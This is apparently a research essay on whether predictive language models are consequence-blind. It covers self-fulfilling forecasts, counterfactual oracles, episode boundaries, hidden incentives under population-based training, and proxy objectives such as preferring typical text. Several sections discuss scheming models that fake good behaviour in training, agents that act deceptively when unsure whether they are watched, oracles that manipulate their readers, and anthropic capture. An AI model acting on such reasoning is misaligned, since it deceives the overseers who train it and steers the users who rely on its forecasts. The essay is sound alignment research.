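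In the startup example, suppose the machine announces 0.75 for many similar startups, and 60% of them succeed. It updates its forecast to 0.6, which discourages investors further, and later updates lower it to 0.1. Had it started at 0.85, it would have drifted up to 0.9. In both cases the machine reaches a self-fulfilling forecast without comparing the possible solutions, and its starting point determines which one it reaches. Where people react against forecasts, the updates may never settle. If a fashion loses its appeal once everyone expects it to be popular, the forecast and the fashion's popularity can keep rising and falling indefinitely.

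The mathematician's reply describes ordinary supervised learning well, but the influence doesn't disappear. Suppose someone regularly asks the machine what they will do and often follows its answer. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and their behaviour becomes more regular still. Together they make the world easier to predict, although nothing inside the machine aims at that.

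A predictor would choose a forecast for its effects if it searched over possible forecasts and compared what each would lead to. This could happen while it is simply trying to write a plausible account of the future. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes a predictor that revises its story until it is consistent. If the story includes a famous forecaster whose predictions always come true, the revisions can settle on a self-fulfilling prophecy. This can happen even if the predictor doesn't recognize itself as that forecaster, as long as it believes such forecasters exist.

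The method for generating text can have a similar effect. Beam search keeps many partial texts in parallel and discards the less probable ones. If a story contains a trusted forecaster, versions in which the forecast turns out false may look incoherent and be discarded, leaving those with self-fulfilling forecasts. This selection comes from the search procedure, so it can happen even if the model's own next-token probabilities are perfectly consequence-blind.

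A learned optimizer could also make the choice. Its objective might be accuracy on a fixed text or accuracy in whatever world results from its output. These objectives agree throughout pretraining, as do the two forecasting policies in Hudson, Jermyn and Treutlein's stock market example, and they differ only once someone acts on the predictions.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

One response is to score a forecaster only where its forecast had no influence. An oracle, in AI safety, is a system that does nothing but answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume pessimistically that an oracle would manipulate its readers if it gained by doing so, and they propose a "counterfactual oracle" that can't gain. It works in four steps:

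1. Someone asks for the value of a quantity F, such as a company's profit, and the oracle produces an answer o.
2. With a small probability, an erasure event E occurs, and no person ever sees the answer.
3. If there is an erasure, an automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule S, such as minus the squared error.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

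The reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The answer with the highest expected reward is E(F | E), the expected value of F in the case where nobody reads the answer. Manipulating readers can't help, because the oracle receives no reward whenever it has readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) expresses this by noting that the actual state of the world no longer affects the oracle's reward, so the incentive to influence it vanishes.

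Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw a forecast, company i made a profit of 26 − i. When people saw it, the profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, a forecast of 6 raised the profit to 7.8.

The network's error fell to zero for the unseen forecasts but not for the published ones. For the company above, the only self-consistent published forecast is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The oracle instead learns to answer 6, which would be correct if nobody saw the forecast.

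Heitzig objects that this answers the wrong question, because the forecast assumes the founder never read it, and she wants to know her chances now that she has. The objection matters less for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that become self-negating. They need a forecast of the flood that will happen if nobody acts, even though acting on it will make it false.

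The design also depends on what people do after an erasure. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment even though nobody sees the oracle's answer, or there is no outcome to score the answer against. Asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure would also undermine the method, because the first oracle could predict that people will read the second one's answer. The first oracle's answer would then describe a world influenced by a forecast.

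Heitzig proposes that the oracle should instead describe what would happen once people read its answer, but report a set of probabilities so that it doesn't have to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts. Under a mild assumption about how people react, the set is the interval between the chance of success if the oracle declines to answer and the self-consistent forecast reached by asking it repeatedly, with each answer taking the previous one into account. If the founder's chance is 0.3 without a forecast and repeated asking lowers the forecast to 0.1, the oracle reports the range from 0.1 to 0.3. That range omits 0.9, though Heitzig also gives a variant that includes every self-fulfilling value. Heitzig acknowledges that proper scoring rules have trouble eliciting sets of probabilities, so a model can't simply learn to give such answers from something like next-token loss.

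Training a counterfactual oracle is similar to ordinary pretraining. Wei Dai (2019) makes the comparison in the title *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* describes a system that learns only in episodes where nobody reads its answers, and doesn't learn in episodes where people do. Pretraining a language model and then releasing it with fixed parameters follows the same division. During pretraining, only the automatic loss calculation uses the model's predictions.

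### Training on text that models wrote

The division no longer holds when the training text depends on earlier predictions. In 2023, *How LLMs are and are not myopic* predicted that language models would generate or influence a growing share of the text that developers train on, and called the effects on consequence-blindness unclear.

Part of the original argument still holds when an older model wrote some of the training text. That text exists before the new model trains on it, so the new model's predictions can't change it, and the table for the two-token web pages stays the same. But a model's outputs can now affect the training of its successors. Next-token loss doesn't reward the older model for this, although incentives that run across rounds of training raise a separate problem.

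Even without any such incentive, the loop can change the text. Suppose a phrase appears in 10% of human documents, and each new model trains on an equal mixture of human documents and documents by the previous model. If people publish the model's documents without selecting among them, the phrase's frequency stays at 10%, and any accidental excess halves with each generation. If people are instead twice as likely to publish a model's document when it contains the phrase, the frequency rises over the generations until it settles at 25%. At that point, 40% of the published model documents contain the phrase, and the average of 40% and 10% is 25%.

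Every model in this example is an accurate, consequence-blind predictor. People do the steering by choosing what to publish, and they may favour text that is easier or harder to predict.

A model's own text creates a further difficulty. Training corrects a prediction only when a token's predicted probability differs from its frequency in the text. Unlike in human text, token frequencies in unselected samples of a model's own output equal its predicted probabilities on average, whatever its habits are. If a model trains only on such samples, only chance differences between them change it.

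A similar ambiguity could arise for a model that only believes it is predicting its own output. The essay reports that larger models sometimes seem to recognize that they are generating text, perhaps because generated text drifts away from anything in the training set. Some commenters reported the same behavior in base models, while another doubted that it happens without prompting and asked for a reproducible demonstration. If it does happen, removing model-written text from the training set wouldn't prevent it, since a model could still encounter its own writing during use. Training on human text doesn't determine what a model should predict in that situation.

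Reinforcement learning differs most from pretraining. It scores text the model has just written and credits earlier tokens for what follows them, so it includes the second part of the gradient, which next-token training leaves out.

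## Where does an episode end for a predictive model?

An episode is the stretch of outputs that training optimizes jointly. If training can reinforce a computation in one place because it lowers the loss in another, both places belong to the same episode. The episode's length limits how far ahead training directly pushes a model to look.

In reinforcement learning, the episode is fairly easy to identify. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains that training reinforces an action according to the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. A chess move can therefore get credit for a win thirty moves later. Pretraining has no games or rewards, and several units could count as its episode.

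### The unit people name and the unit training uses

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023, section *Two concepts of an "episode"*), a report on whether AIs would fake good behaviour in training to gain power later, distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever natural-seeming unit developers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a chatbot. The incentivized episode is the period after an action in which its consequences can affect the gradients. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, it can't punish a model for ignoring consequences more than six months away, so the incentivized episode is at most six months long and may be much shorter.

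The natural unit of a task often matches the span over which training pushes a model to plan ahead, because developers tend to give reward at the end of a natural unit and then reset the environment. But they can differ. In one of Carlsmith's examples, someone who treated each token of a language model's output as an episode would wrongly conclude that training never pushes the model to prepare for later tokens.

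### From one token to the next model

In pretraining, gradients from later losses flow back through attention to a model's earlier hidden states but not to its earlier predictions. An episode is therefore one token long for the model's outputs and one context window long for its hidden states, where the context window is the stretch of text the model processes together.

The edge of the window is a much firmer boundary. Imagine that each passage in a batch has its own copy of the parameters, as each position did in the analysis of pre-caching. If passage a uses copy θ⁽ᵃ⁾ and passage b has loss ℓ⁽ᵇ⁾, then

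$$\nabla_{\theta^{(a)}}\, \ell^{(b)} = 0 \quad \text{whenever } a \neq b$$

because nothing the model computes in one passage enters the other. Passages in a batch do affect each other's training. The update adds up the slopes from all of them, so they compete for the model's limited capacity. But no computation can earn credit by preparing for a different passage.

The same reasoning applies to a document that is too long for one window. Suppose developers split a detective novel of 300,000 tokens into three passages of 100,000. Training doesn't reward the model for storing a clue while processing the first passage if the clue would help only with the last chapter. If the first passage came in an earlier batch, the parameters may have picked up the characters' names, which lowers the loss on the second passage. Gradient descent doesn't take this benefit into account either, because it follows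 the slope of the loss on the current batch and ignores how an update will affect later ones. A model that carried its hidden states from one window to the next would have a longer episode only if training also passed gradients back between the windows.

Credit can flow across the whole training run if developers train several versions with different settings and keep the one with the lowest final loss. A version that did badly in the first week and well in the last would win this comparison. Carlsmith calls such a layer of selection an outer loop, and he includes the informal kind in which researchers try out learning algorithms and keep those that work. He considers these informal pressures too weak, compared with gradient descent, to matter much. Selection in pretraining is also limited because no version can change the text it will see later. The comparison can therefore favour versions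 that learn quickly, but not versions that steer their later training data.

After a training run ends, next-token loss does not reward the model for text that ends up in its successors' training data. The remaining pressure comes from survival, since models whose tendencies spread more effectively will, as Carlsmith notes, become more common over time. If developers built each new model by continuing to train the most popular earlier one, a habit that made a model popular would carry over even though no loss had rewarded it. Carlsmith also considers this pressure weak.

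### An objective that reaches further than the credit does

Episode boundaries limit what training directly rewards, but a learned optimizer's own objective can extend beyond them. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that training rewards for collecting as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. It could learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, and a model with that goal might do just as well in every ten-minute test. He adds that evolution has been running for only a few billion years, yet some people make plans for the next trillion.

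For a predictor, the corresponding goal is long-run predictive accuracy, which Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues kept on their list. An agent with this goal might accept a bad prediction now to make later ones easier.

Suppose a woman drinks coffee or tea with equal probability each day, and each morning she reads a model's forecast. Honest forecasts of 50% have an expected log loss of 0.69 nats a day, or 20.8 over 30 days. If a 99% forecast of coffee on the first day would make her choose coffee 99% of the time from then on, that forecast would have an expected loss of 2.31. Continuing to forecast 99% would add 0.056 on each of the other 29 days, for a total of 3.9. An agent minimizing only today's loss would give the honest forecast, while one minimizing the month's total would not.

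In pretraining, the same two agents would be reading an old diary. The long-run agent can't change what the woman drank, so its best policy is to forecast 50% every day, exactly as the short-sighted agent does. Their losses are then identical, and gradient descent favors neither. Gradient descent would correct the long-run agent only if the agent mistakenly believed that the diary would respond to its forecasts, because its confident forecast would then add 1.6 nats of loss with no later gain. Correcting that belief would be enough to remove the extra loss, even if the agent kept its long-run goal.

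This leaves open how likely the long-run goal is. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues note that the pretraining objective seems highly myopic, so gradient descent would need an extra step to make a model care about the distant future. But they also expect a good predictor of people to contain machinery for long-term planning, because people plan, and they think gradient descent might repurpose that machinery. They consider this especially likely once reinforcement learning begins. Carlsmith's estimate of about 25% for scheming doesn't settle the question, because it assumes that developers are training a goal-directed AI sophisticated enough to scheme, and a base model may not be one.

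Carlsmith also admits that the boundary is hard to draw precisely. A goal that extends past the episode might earn more reward within it, for example if it took up less of the model's capacity. Training would then favour that goal, even though no gradient depended on consequences beyond the episode.

### A hidden incentive and an outer loop

Outer loops may be weak in ordinary pretraining, but they can completely change what a simple learner does. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that can affect their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender graded on predicting clicks can do better by learning its readers' tastes or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would improve performance, and "hidden" if the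 learner wouldn't learn the behaviour at more than chance levels, even with unlimited capacity and training.

They built two very simple environments, which they call unit tests, to find out which training methods keep such an incentive hidden. In one, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Its reward depends on its current move and its previous one:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
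|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers a learner's reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −0.5. The researchers set the training algorithm to count only the current round's reward, so a learner passes the test if it defects.

The basic learner adjusted its probability of defecting with a policy-gradient algorithm, which makes a move more likely the more reward came with it. Suppose it cooperates 80% of the time, so it starts 80% of rounds with a bonus of 1 from the round before. Carlsmith was unsure whether this would reinforce cooperation. On average it does not, because the bonus arrives whichever move comes next. The average push on each move is its own probability times the other move's probability, so the bonus pushes equally hard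 towards cooperating (0.8 × 0.2) and towards defecting (0.2 × 0.8). These pushes cancel, leaving only the reward lost by cooperating, so the learner drifts towards defection. In the experiments, the basic learners almost never failed the test.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the game. At regular intervals, the procedure replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes each learner's learning rate. It ranks the learners by their reward in the last round of the interval. That reward includes the bonus from the round before, so a steady cooperator ranks above a steady defector. A learner that has just switched to defecting gets 0.5 and ranks first, but one round later it gets −0.5 and falls below the cooperators. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often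 ended up cooperating, even though the reward was the same as before and each learner's own updates still didn't account for future rewards.

The other unit test is closer to what a language model does, because the learner only makes predictions. It predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. Forecasting zero for each minimizes the current loss, but a forecast above 0.5 for one number removes the randomness from the other at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, always forecasting zero gives an average loss of 2 per step, while repeatedly forecasting just over 0.5 for the first number gives about 1.25. Ordinary gradient descent still settled near zero, because the gradient of the current loss doesn't include the forecast's effect on the next step. Population-based training again pushed learners towards forecasts above 0.5.

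One explanation is that the outer loop evaluates learners over a longer period than gradient descent does. Krueger and colleagues tested this by replacing population-based training with an outer loop that maximized total reward over several rounds. This loop also produced cooperation, but only when it counted more than one round. Population-based training could produce cooperation even when it selected after every round, so it must also work in another way. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperation correlates with the bonus even within one round.

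That correlation can mislead a learner with no outer loop. Q-learning estimates the reward each move brings and usually plays the move with the higher estimate. A learner that mostly cooperates collects most of its evidence about cooperating in rounds that start with the bonus, which makes cooperating look better than it is. In 10 of 30 runs, a version of Q-learning that ignored future rewards settled into cooperating most of the time. To get this result, the researchers had to contrive the start by giving the learner an invented memory of defecting and getting −0.5 and including the bonus in its first round. Without those, it always learned to defect.

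The researchers also simulated a news recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. In 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner than ordinary training did, and it changed users' interests and the mix of users more. It caused more change only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, and less change below that. The simulation is crude, since every recommendation shifts the users somewhat by design, but the result suggests that weak learners may not pursue an incentive that stronger ones do.

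The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through different copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefits whichever learner arrives next. It returned the results of both unit tests nearly to normal, although learners in small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the change in the simulated users.

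In this paper's terms, pretraining on fixed text creates no incentive to influence later text, so an outer loop has no hidden incentive to reveal. This would change if a model kept learning to predict its users' messages from live conversations. Its replies could make those messages more predictable, and developers who repeatedly copied the best-scoring versions would be running the kind of outer loop that made Krueger's learners cooperate.

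### Taking the test to language models

In *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs* (2023), Krueger proposed applying the prisoner's dilemma test to language models. The proposal includes no results. He expected pretraining to produce a consequence-blind model but wanted to check whether a learned optimizer or an unusual way of making decisions might prevent this.

The main difficulty is that the test is meant for learning algorithms, and a pretrained model is the product of one, so someone has to tell the model what the game rewards. A prompt could do this, but Krueger thought a failure would then be hard to interpret and might depend heavily on the wording. He preferred to fine-tune the model on the game with reinforcement learning that counts only the current reward. If the model still cooperated with its future self, he would take this as fairly strong evidence that the system was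 malign and recommend not deploying it.

That reading seems too strong for a base model, because the model might be predicting a far-sighted person. Krueger lists imitation as a more mundane explanation for failure, and a commenter called it a central obstacle to testing language models this way. Krueger suggested moving the test far from anything in the training text, perhaps into an invented language, and the commenter suggested looking for a behaviour that persists across a surprisingly wide range of prompts. The 2020 paper is also probably in the training data, so a capable model might recognize the test and act accordingly.

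No one appears to have published a run of Krueger's test on a language model since. Researchers have had language models play many ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which the model faces a separate opponent and nothing conceals the value of cooperating. These studies support the worry about prompts. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) describes a tournament between language models and classical strategies. The instructions strongly affected how the models played, so the researchers tried several prompts and kept the one that gave the most consistent results. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that claims about whether models are cooperative or selfish need checking against small changes, such as presenting the same personality as prose, a list or a table. A single prompted version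 of Krueger's test would provide little evidence about the model's own objective.

### Valuing only the present and still acting for the future

An optimizer that cares only about its current episode might still act for the sake of later ones. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a 2021 essay, argues this using a button that gives an agent a reward of 1 in the current episode but reduces its reward in the next episode by 10. An agent that values only the current episode should press the button. The essay's goal is an agent that reliably does so, because one that refrains is giving up reward now for reward later, as a deceptive model would.

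One reason an agent might not press is that its predecessors reason as it does. An agent that presses can be confident that the previous agent also pressed, which leaves it with 1 − 10 = −9, while an agent that refrains can be confident that the previous agent refrained, which leaves it with 0. Refraining is evidence about what the predecessor did, though it doesn't cause the predecessor to do anything. Choosing based on this kind of correlation between similar reasoners is called superrationality. A similar correlation misled the Q-learners, but here the agent works it out by reasoning.

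An agent may also be uncertain about which moment it is in. Suppose that pressing the button costs 10 to every agent after step 1,000, and that an agent assigns probability q to being one of them. Its expected reward for pressing is

$$1 - 10q$$

so it refrains if q is above 10%. The agent still cares only about itself at the present moment, but it doesn't know which moment that is. The essay applies this to deception: an agent that can't tell whether it is in training or in use may behave deceptively if the expected benefit outweighs the cost.

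Uncertainty about identity has a similar effect. In one of the essay's examples, Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. If there is a 50% chance that the game swaps their moves, each expects 0.5 when exactly one chooses to defect. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, even for a selfish player.

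In a stranger case, an agent has two buttons. The first gives it 1 reward and ends everything. The second takes 1 from it and gives 10 to the agent before it. The first looks better to an agent that already exists. But its predecessor might be simulating it to decide whether to let it exist, and an agent that takes this possibility seriously may press the second.

Pretraining provides no such buttons, so these arguments concern what an optimizer would do after training. Reinforcement learning could train against some of them. A later commenter on the essay thinks that policy-gradient training pushes reward-seeking agents to defect in prisoner's dilemmas if the training includes them, while selection between whole policies might encourage the agents to cooperate. The commenter still worried about anthropic capture, in which someone runs many simulations of an AI so that the AI gives weight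 to being in one. Redwood Research's *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives* (2026) lists anthropic capture and rewards that arrive long after the action as ways distant parties might influence a reward-seeking AI.

Anthropic capture could affect even an optimizer whose only objective is to predict the next token. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues raise this possibility for the general inductor, the structure on their list that considers every process that could have produced its input. Suppose a passage occurs once on the real web, and someone runs 99 simulations in which the same passage ends with a word of their choosing. A predictor that counts all 100 cases equally will put 99% on that word, so whoever ran the simulations has determined its answer even though its objective covers only a single token. A predictor avoids this if it assumes that its text comes from a particular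 physical source, such as certain websites in certain years.

The essay's suggested remedy for agents is a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, whose followers defect against copies of themselves and never wonder who they are. One commenter thought that giving an AI such precise beliefs about its own identity would be about as hard as aligning it. Standard causal decision theory, which counts only the effects that an action causes, comes close to this remedy, but the essay predicts that agents would abandon it because they would do better on many problems by changing how they decide. In another proposal, lonely causal decision theory, an agent treats every other agent's decisions, and its own later ones, as beyond its influence. *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI* offers this as proof that a truly myopic optimizer is possible, but concedes that specifying what counts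 as an agent makes the design more complex.

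## Could the objective be plausibility or pattern continuation instead of accuracy?

An optimizer that aims for accurate predictions, whether one token or a month ahead, has the goal that next-token loss selects for. A learned optimizer might instead search for text that looks plausible. That would be a proxy objective tied to the data, because the optimizer could score a candidate output without working out who wrote the text or what that person would write next. A model with this goal would predict anything unusual unreliably, since it would choose the account that reads best over the most likely one.

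### Three proxies and where they fail

Suppose the optimizer prefers typical text, meaning text that is common in general. Bayes' rule shows what this preference gets wrong:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \; P(\text{output})$$

The last factor is how common the output is overall, and the factor before it measures how well the output fits this input. An accurate predictor needs both, but an optimizer with this proxy gives too much weight to how common the output is. For example, a web page might print a coded message and then its solution, a strange sentence like "the bishop ironed his soup". An accurate predictor that can read the code expects that sentence, while the optimizer favours an ordinary one.

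An optimizer might instead prefer to continue whatever pattern the text has set up. A list of the number of days in each month begins 31, 28, 31, 30, 31, 30, 31. The numbers have alternated since March, so continuing the pattern would give 30. But August has 31 days, so an accurate predictor that recognizes the list predicts 31.

A preference for grammatical, fluent text leads to bad predictions when the writer isn't fluent. In an essay by someone learning English, "Yesterday she go to the market and" probably continues with "buy". An optimizer that favours fluent prose gives too much probability to "bought".

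These proxies can also conflict. Repeating the learner's mistake continues a pattern but isn't fluent, and writing the same sentence fifty times continues a pattern but isn't typical. So a model's tendency to repeat itself isn't evidence that it prefers plausible text in general.

### Pain, genes and next tokens

A commenter on *Partial Agency* expected learned objectives to be simple, fast, and easy to specify in terms of a model's inputs, like an animal's aversion to pain. Pain reaches an animal through its own nerves, so avoiding pain is an easy goal to build in. Evolution selects for the spread of genes, but an animal would need an elaborate model of the world even to represent that as a goal.

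Hubinger and colleagues made a similar argument in 2019. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain can skip this calculation. They therefore describe a proxy as a kind of precomputation, in which training selects a goal that usually serves the base objective and the optimizer can spend its effort on achieving that goal. This works only if the proxy and the base objective stay related in a fairly stable way.

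They also expect proxy objectives to appear before the base objective. An optimizer with a proxy objective needs to know how its actions affect the proxy. To pursue the base objective, it may also need to know how the proxy affects the base objective, but that knowledge is useless until it knows how to affect the proxy. Gradient descent improves a model in small steps, so it may first produce an optimizer that is good at pursuing proxies and only later, if at all, one that pursues the base objective.

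The case for a proxy objective is weaker for text prediction than for evolution. Early humans couldn't observe DNA, so their senses gave them no information about what evolution was selecting for. A base model predicts the next token, which appears in its input one position later, so accuracy is about as easy to specify in terms of the input as fluency is. The small circuits that fit a rule to the numbers in their context already work this way, scoring candidate rules against tokens that have arrived. A better reason to expect a proxy is that judging whether a continuation reads well may take less computation than working out what a particular writer would say.

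### Does further training remove the proxy?

A commenter in that thread replied that simple objectives predict worse on varied data, which implies that continued training should replace a proxy objective. The commenter allowed that something else might happen first, such as a deceptively aligned optimizer emerging.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues ruled out a proxy-seeking agent for a similar reason. They think prediction is a simple enough objective that further training would replace the proxy with it. Nearly all the difficulty of predicting text lies in modelling the world, which any competent model has to do anyway, so the instruction to minimize the loss should be very easy to encode. This is compatible with the 2019 expectation that models learn proxies first, because it concerns the objective a model has at the end of training.

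But even if an objective is easy to encode, training does little to replace the proxy with it when the proxy does worse only on rare inputs. Suppose that at one token in a million the right continuation looks odd. An accurate predictor gives it a probability of 0.9, and an optimizer that favours typical text gives it 0.01. The proxy then adds ln(0.9/0.01), or about 4.5 nats, to the loss at each of these tokens, which averages to 0.0000045 nats per token over all the training text. The average loss of GPT-2 small in the earlier pre-caching experiments was 3.28, so almost any other use of the same parameters would reduce the loss more.

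Training would push harder against the proxy if it failed in many different ways. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of odd continuation, each as rare as this one, and a single change to the model, such as tracking a writer's own habits, would fix the proxy's errors on all of them. That change would lower the average loss by 0.0045 nats per token. A training text of 10 trillion tokens would contain 10 million examples of each kind, which is plenty to learn from.

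The reply is therefore convincing against a proxy that governs all of a model's predictions, because such a proxy would fail on the misspellings, jokes, tables and bad poetry that are common in web text. It is much less convincing against a narrow bias that appears in only one kind of unusual text. A narrow bias is also less likely to come from an objective.

### Answers that follow common strings

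The best-known evidence of such biases comes from McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eleven tasks, most of which a simple, deterministic procedure can solve. They predicted that the models would do better when the right answer was a common piece of text, even where this should make no difference.

One task was to decode rot-13, a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence but only 13% when it was a jumble of unlikely words. When asked to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't. Given a cipher with a shift of 12, which is much rarer on the web, GPT-4 produced a fluent but wrong answer, decoding "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not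 prepared for the apocalypse yet".

GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

An optimizer whose objective was typical text might make errors like these, but McCoy and colleagues explain them without one. A model that has learned a cipher imperfectly is left with several possible solutions, and its best guess depends partly on how common each one is. How common a solution is wouldn't matter if the model had learned the cipher perfectly, because a cipher has only one correct solution.

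Suppose the coded word is "tine", a prong of a fork. The model's imperfect knowledge of the cipher gives the coded letters a probability of 0.9 if the word is "tine" and 0.05 if the word is "time". Suppose also that "time" is 1,000 times more common. The probability of "tine" is then

$$\frac{0.9 \times 1}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 1000} \approx 0.018$$

So a model whose only objective is accuracy should answer "time". If it could decode the cipher perfectly, the 0.05 would be zero and it should answer "tine". McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should resemble those of a system that performs this calculation, not that models literally perform it.

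The two explanations imply different behavior in better models. If uncertainty causes the errors, a model that becomes more certain of the procedure should be less biased toward common text. An optimizer that prefers common text for its own sake should keep favoring it even when it has the right answer.

### What changed in later models

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On the original versions of the tests, the accuracy gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. For example, o1-preview scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters. The gap returned when they made the tasks harder, for instance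 by asking the model to sort words that all began with the same letter.

The preference for common answers was more persistent. On shift ciphers, o1 was right 92% of the time for the most probable answers and 47% for the least probable. It did far better than GPT-4, which scored 51% and 13%, but its gap was wider, at 45 percentage points instead of 38. The wider gap doesn't refute the uncertainty explanation, because o1 got more than half of the least probable messages wrong and so clearly hadn't mastered the cipher. McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1 may also favour chains of reasoning that lead to probable answers, because such answers look more plausible.

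Some of the simple failures have since become less common. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test on six models. The models answered correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with a high level of reasoning, and the two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition. These totals don't show whether the wrong answers tended to be common numbers. But a strong preference for typical answers should have caused more errors, so on this task the preference is either weak or easy for reasoning to override.

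### Familiar questions with one detail changed

Models in 2026 still often give the usual answer to a question that only resembles a familiar one. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 riddles to remove the trick. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday is three days after Friday.

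Researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without extended reasoning. The models answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones, and in 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles they looked for a trick that wasn't there. A group of 100 people answered 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones correctly. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) also found that when someone changes a familiar puzzle, models keep their old reasoning more often than not.

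The models had memorized some of the riddles. Given the first 40% of a riddle, they could reproduce the rest nearly word for word for up to 43% of the riddles. The better they had memorized a riddle, the more often they solved it and the less often they solved its altered version. Inverse scaling, in which models do worse at a task as they become more capable, was not the overall pattern, even though larger models tend to memorize more. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy of the nine models, and its accuracy fell the least on the altered riddles.

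A base model that predicts the famous answer to a slightly altered riddle could be right about the text. On the web, a passage that differs from a famous riddle by one word is probably the same riddle with a slip in it, and the famous answer probably follows. Fascendini and colleagues consider a similar objection, that the models are making a rational statistical inference, and reply that the models still don't check whether the question calls for a trick. That is a fair criticism of a reasoner, but it leaves open whether the model's objective is accuracy or typical answers.

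However, the nine models were answering as assistants, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with an explanation. A good prediction of a careful assistant's reply would include the literal answer. The failure therefore looks like a learned association between the form of a riddle and a clever reply. The results can be explained without assuming that the models searched for riddle-like answers.

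The same thing happens with ordinary advice. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) asked eight models questions such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. Walking is usually sensible for short distances, but here the car has to get there too. The models averaged 40% on questions of this type. Across all 100 questions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, scored 80.3%, while the older GPT-4o scored 39.7%.

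Extended thinking raised the overall scores by only about 3 points, and some scores fell. GPT-5.4 did 26.7 points worse on everyday physics questions with extended thinking. This looks like inverse scaling, but the evidence is weak because Tang reports only 15 responses per model in each of the 20 categories, so the drop amounts to four answers. By contrast, GPT-5.4 scored 31 points higher than GPT-4o over the full set of 300.

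*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) offers some evidence that models and people find similar things difficult. Across 42 openly available models, a model's confidence on an everyday reasoning item predicted how many people got the item right. Human accuracy was about 5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in model confidence, and this barely changed after the researchers controlled for how common the word sequences were. If models only preferred common strings, controlling for this should have removed most of the relationship. The result is consistent with a predictor that has learned what people find hard, but also with a model that finds the same things hard for other reasons.

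### Loops and copied mistakes

Language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same text. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that this was common in open reasoning models at low temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable tokens more often.

An accurate model can produce this kind of repetition without a preference for repetition. Suppose that after a sentence has appeared three times in a row, it appears again 40% of the time, the other 60% is spread over hundreds of continuations, and these odds stay the same after each further repetition. A perfectly accurate model gives the sentence a probability of 0.4 each time. If the software always picks the most probable continuation, the sentence repeats forever. If the software samples from the model's probabilities, the chance of ten more repetitions is about 1 in 10,000.

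This can't fully explain looping, because smaller models trained to imitate a larger one loop a lot even when the larger one rarely does. If they had learned the larger model's probabilities correctly, they would loop just as rarely. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute much of the looping to errors in learning. They also built an artificial task of finding paths through graphs, and found that transformers tend to make errors that are correlated over time, so they keep repeating the same few actions. This happened even where the task wasn't hard.

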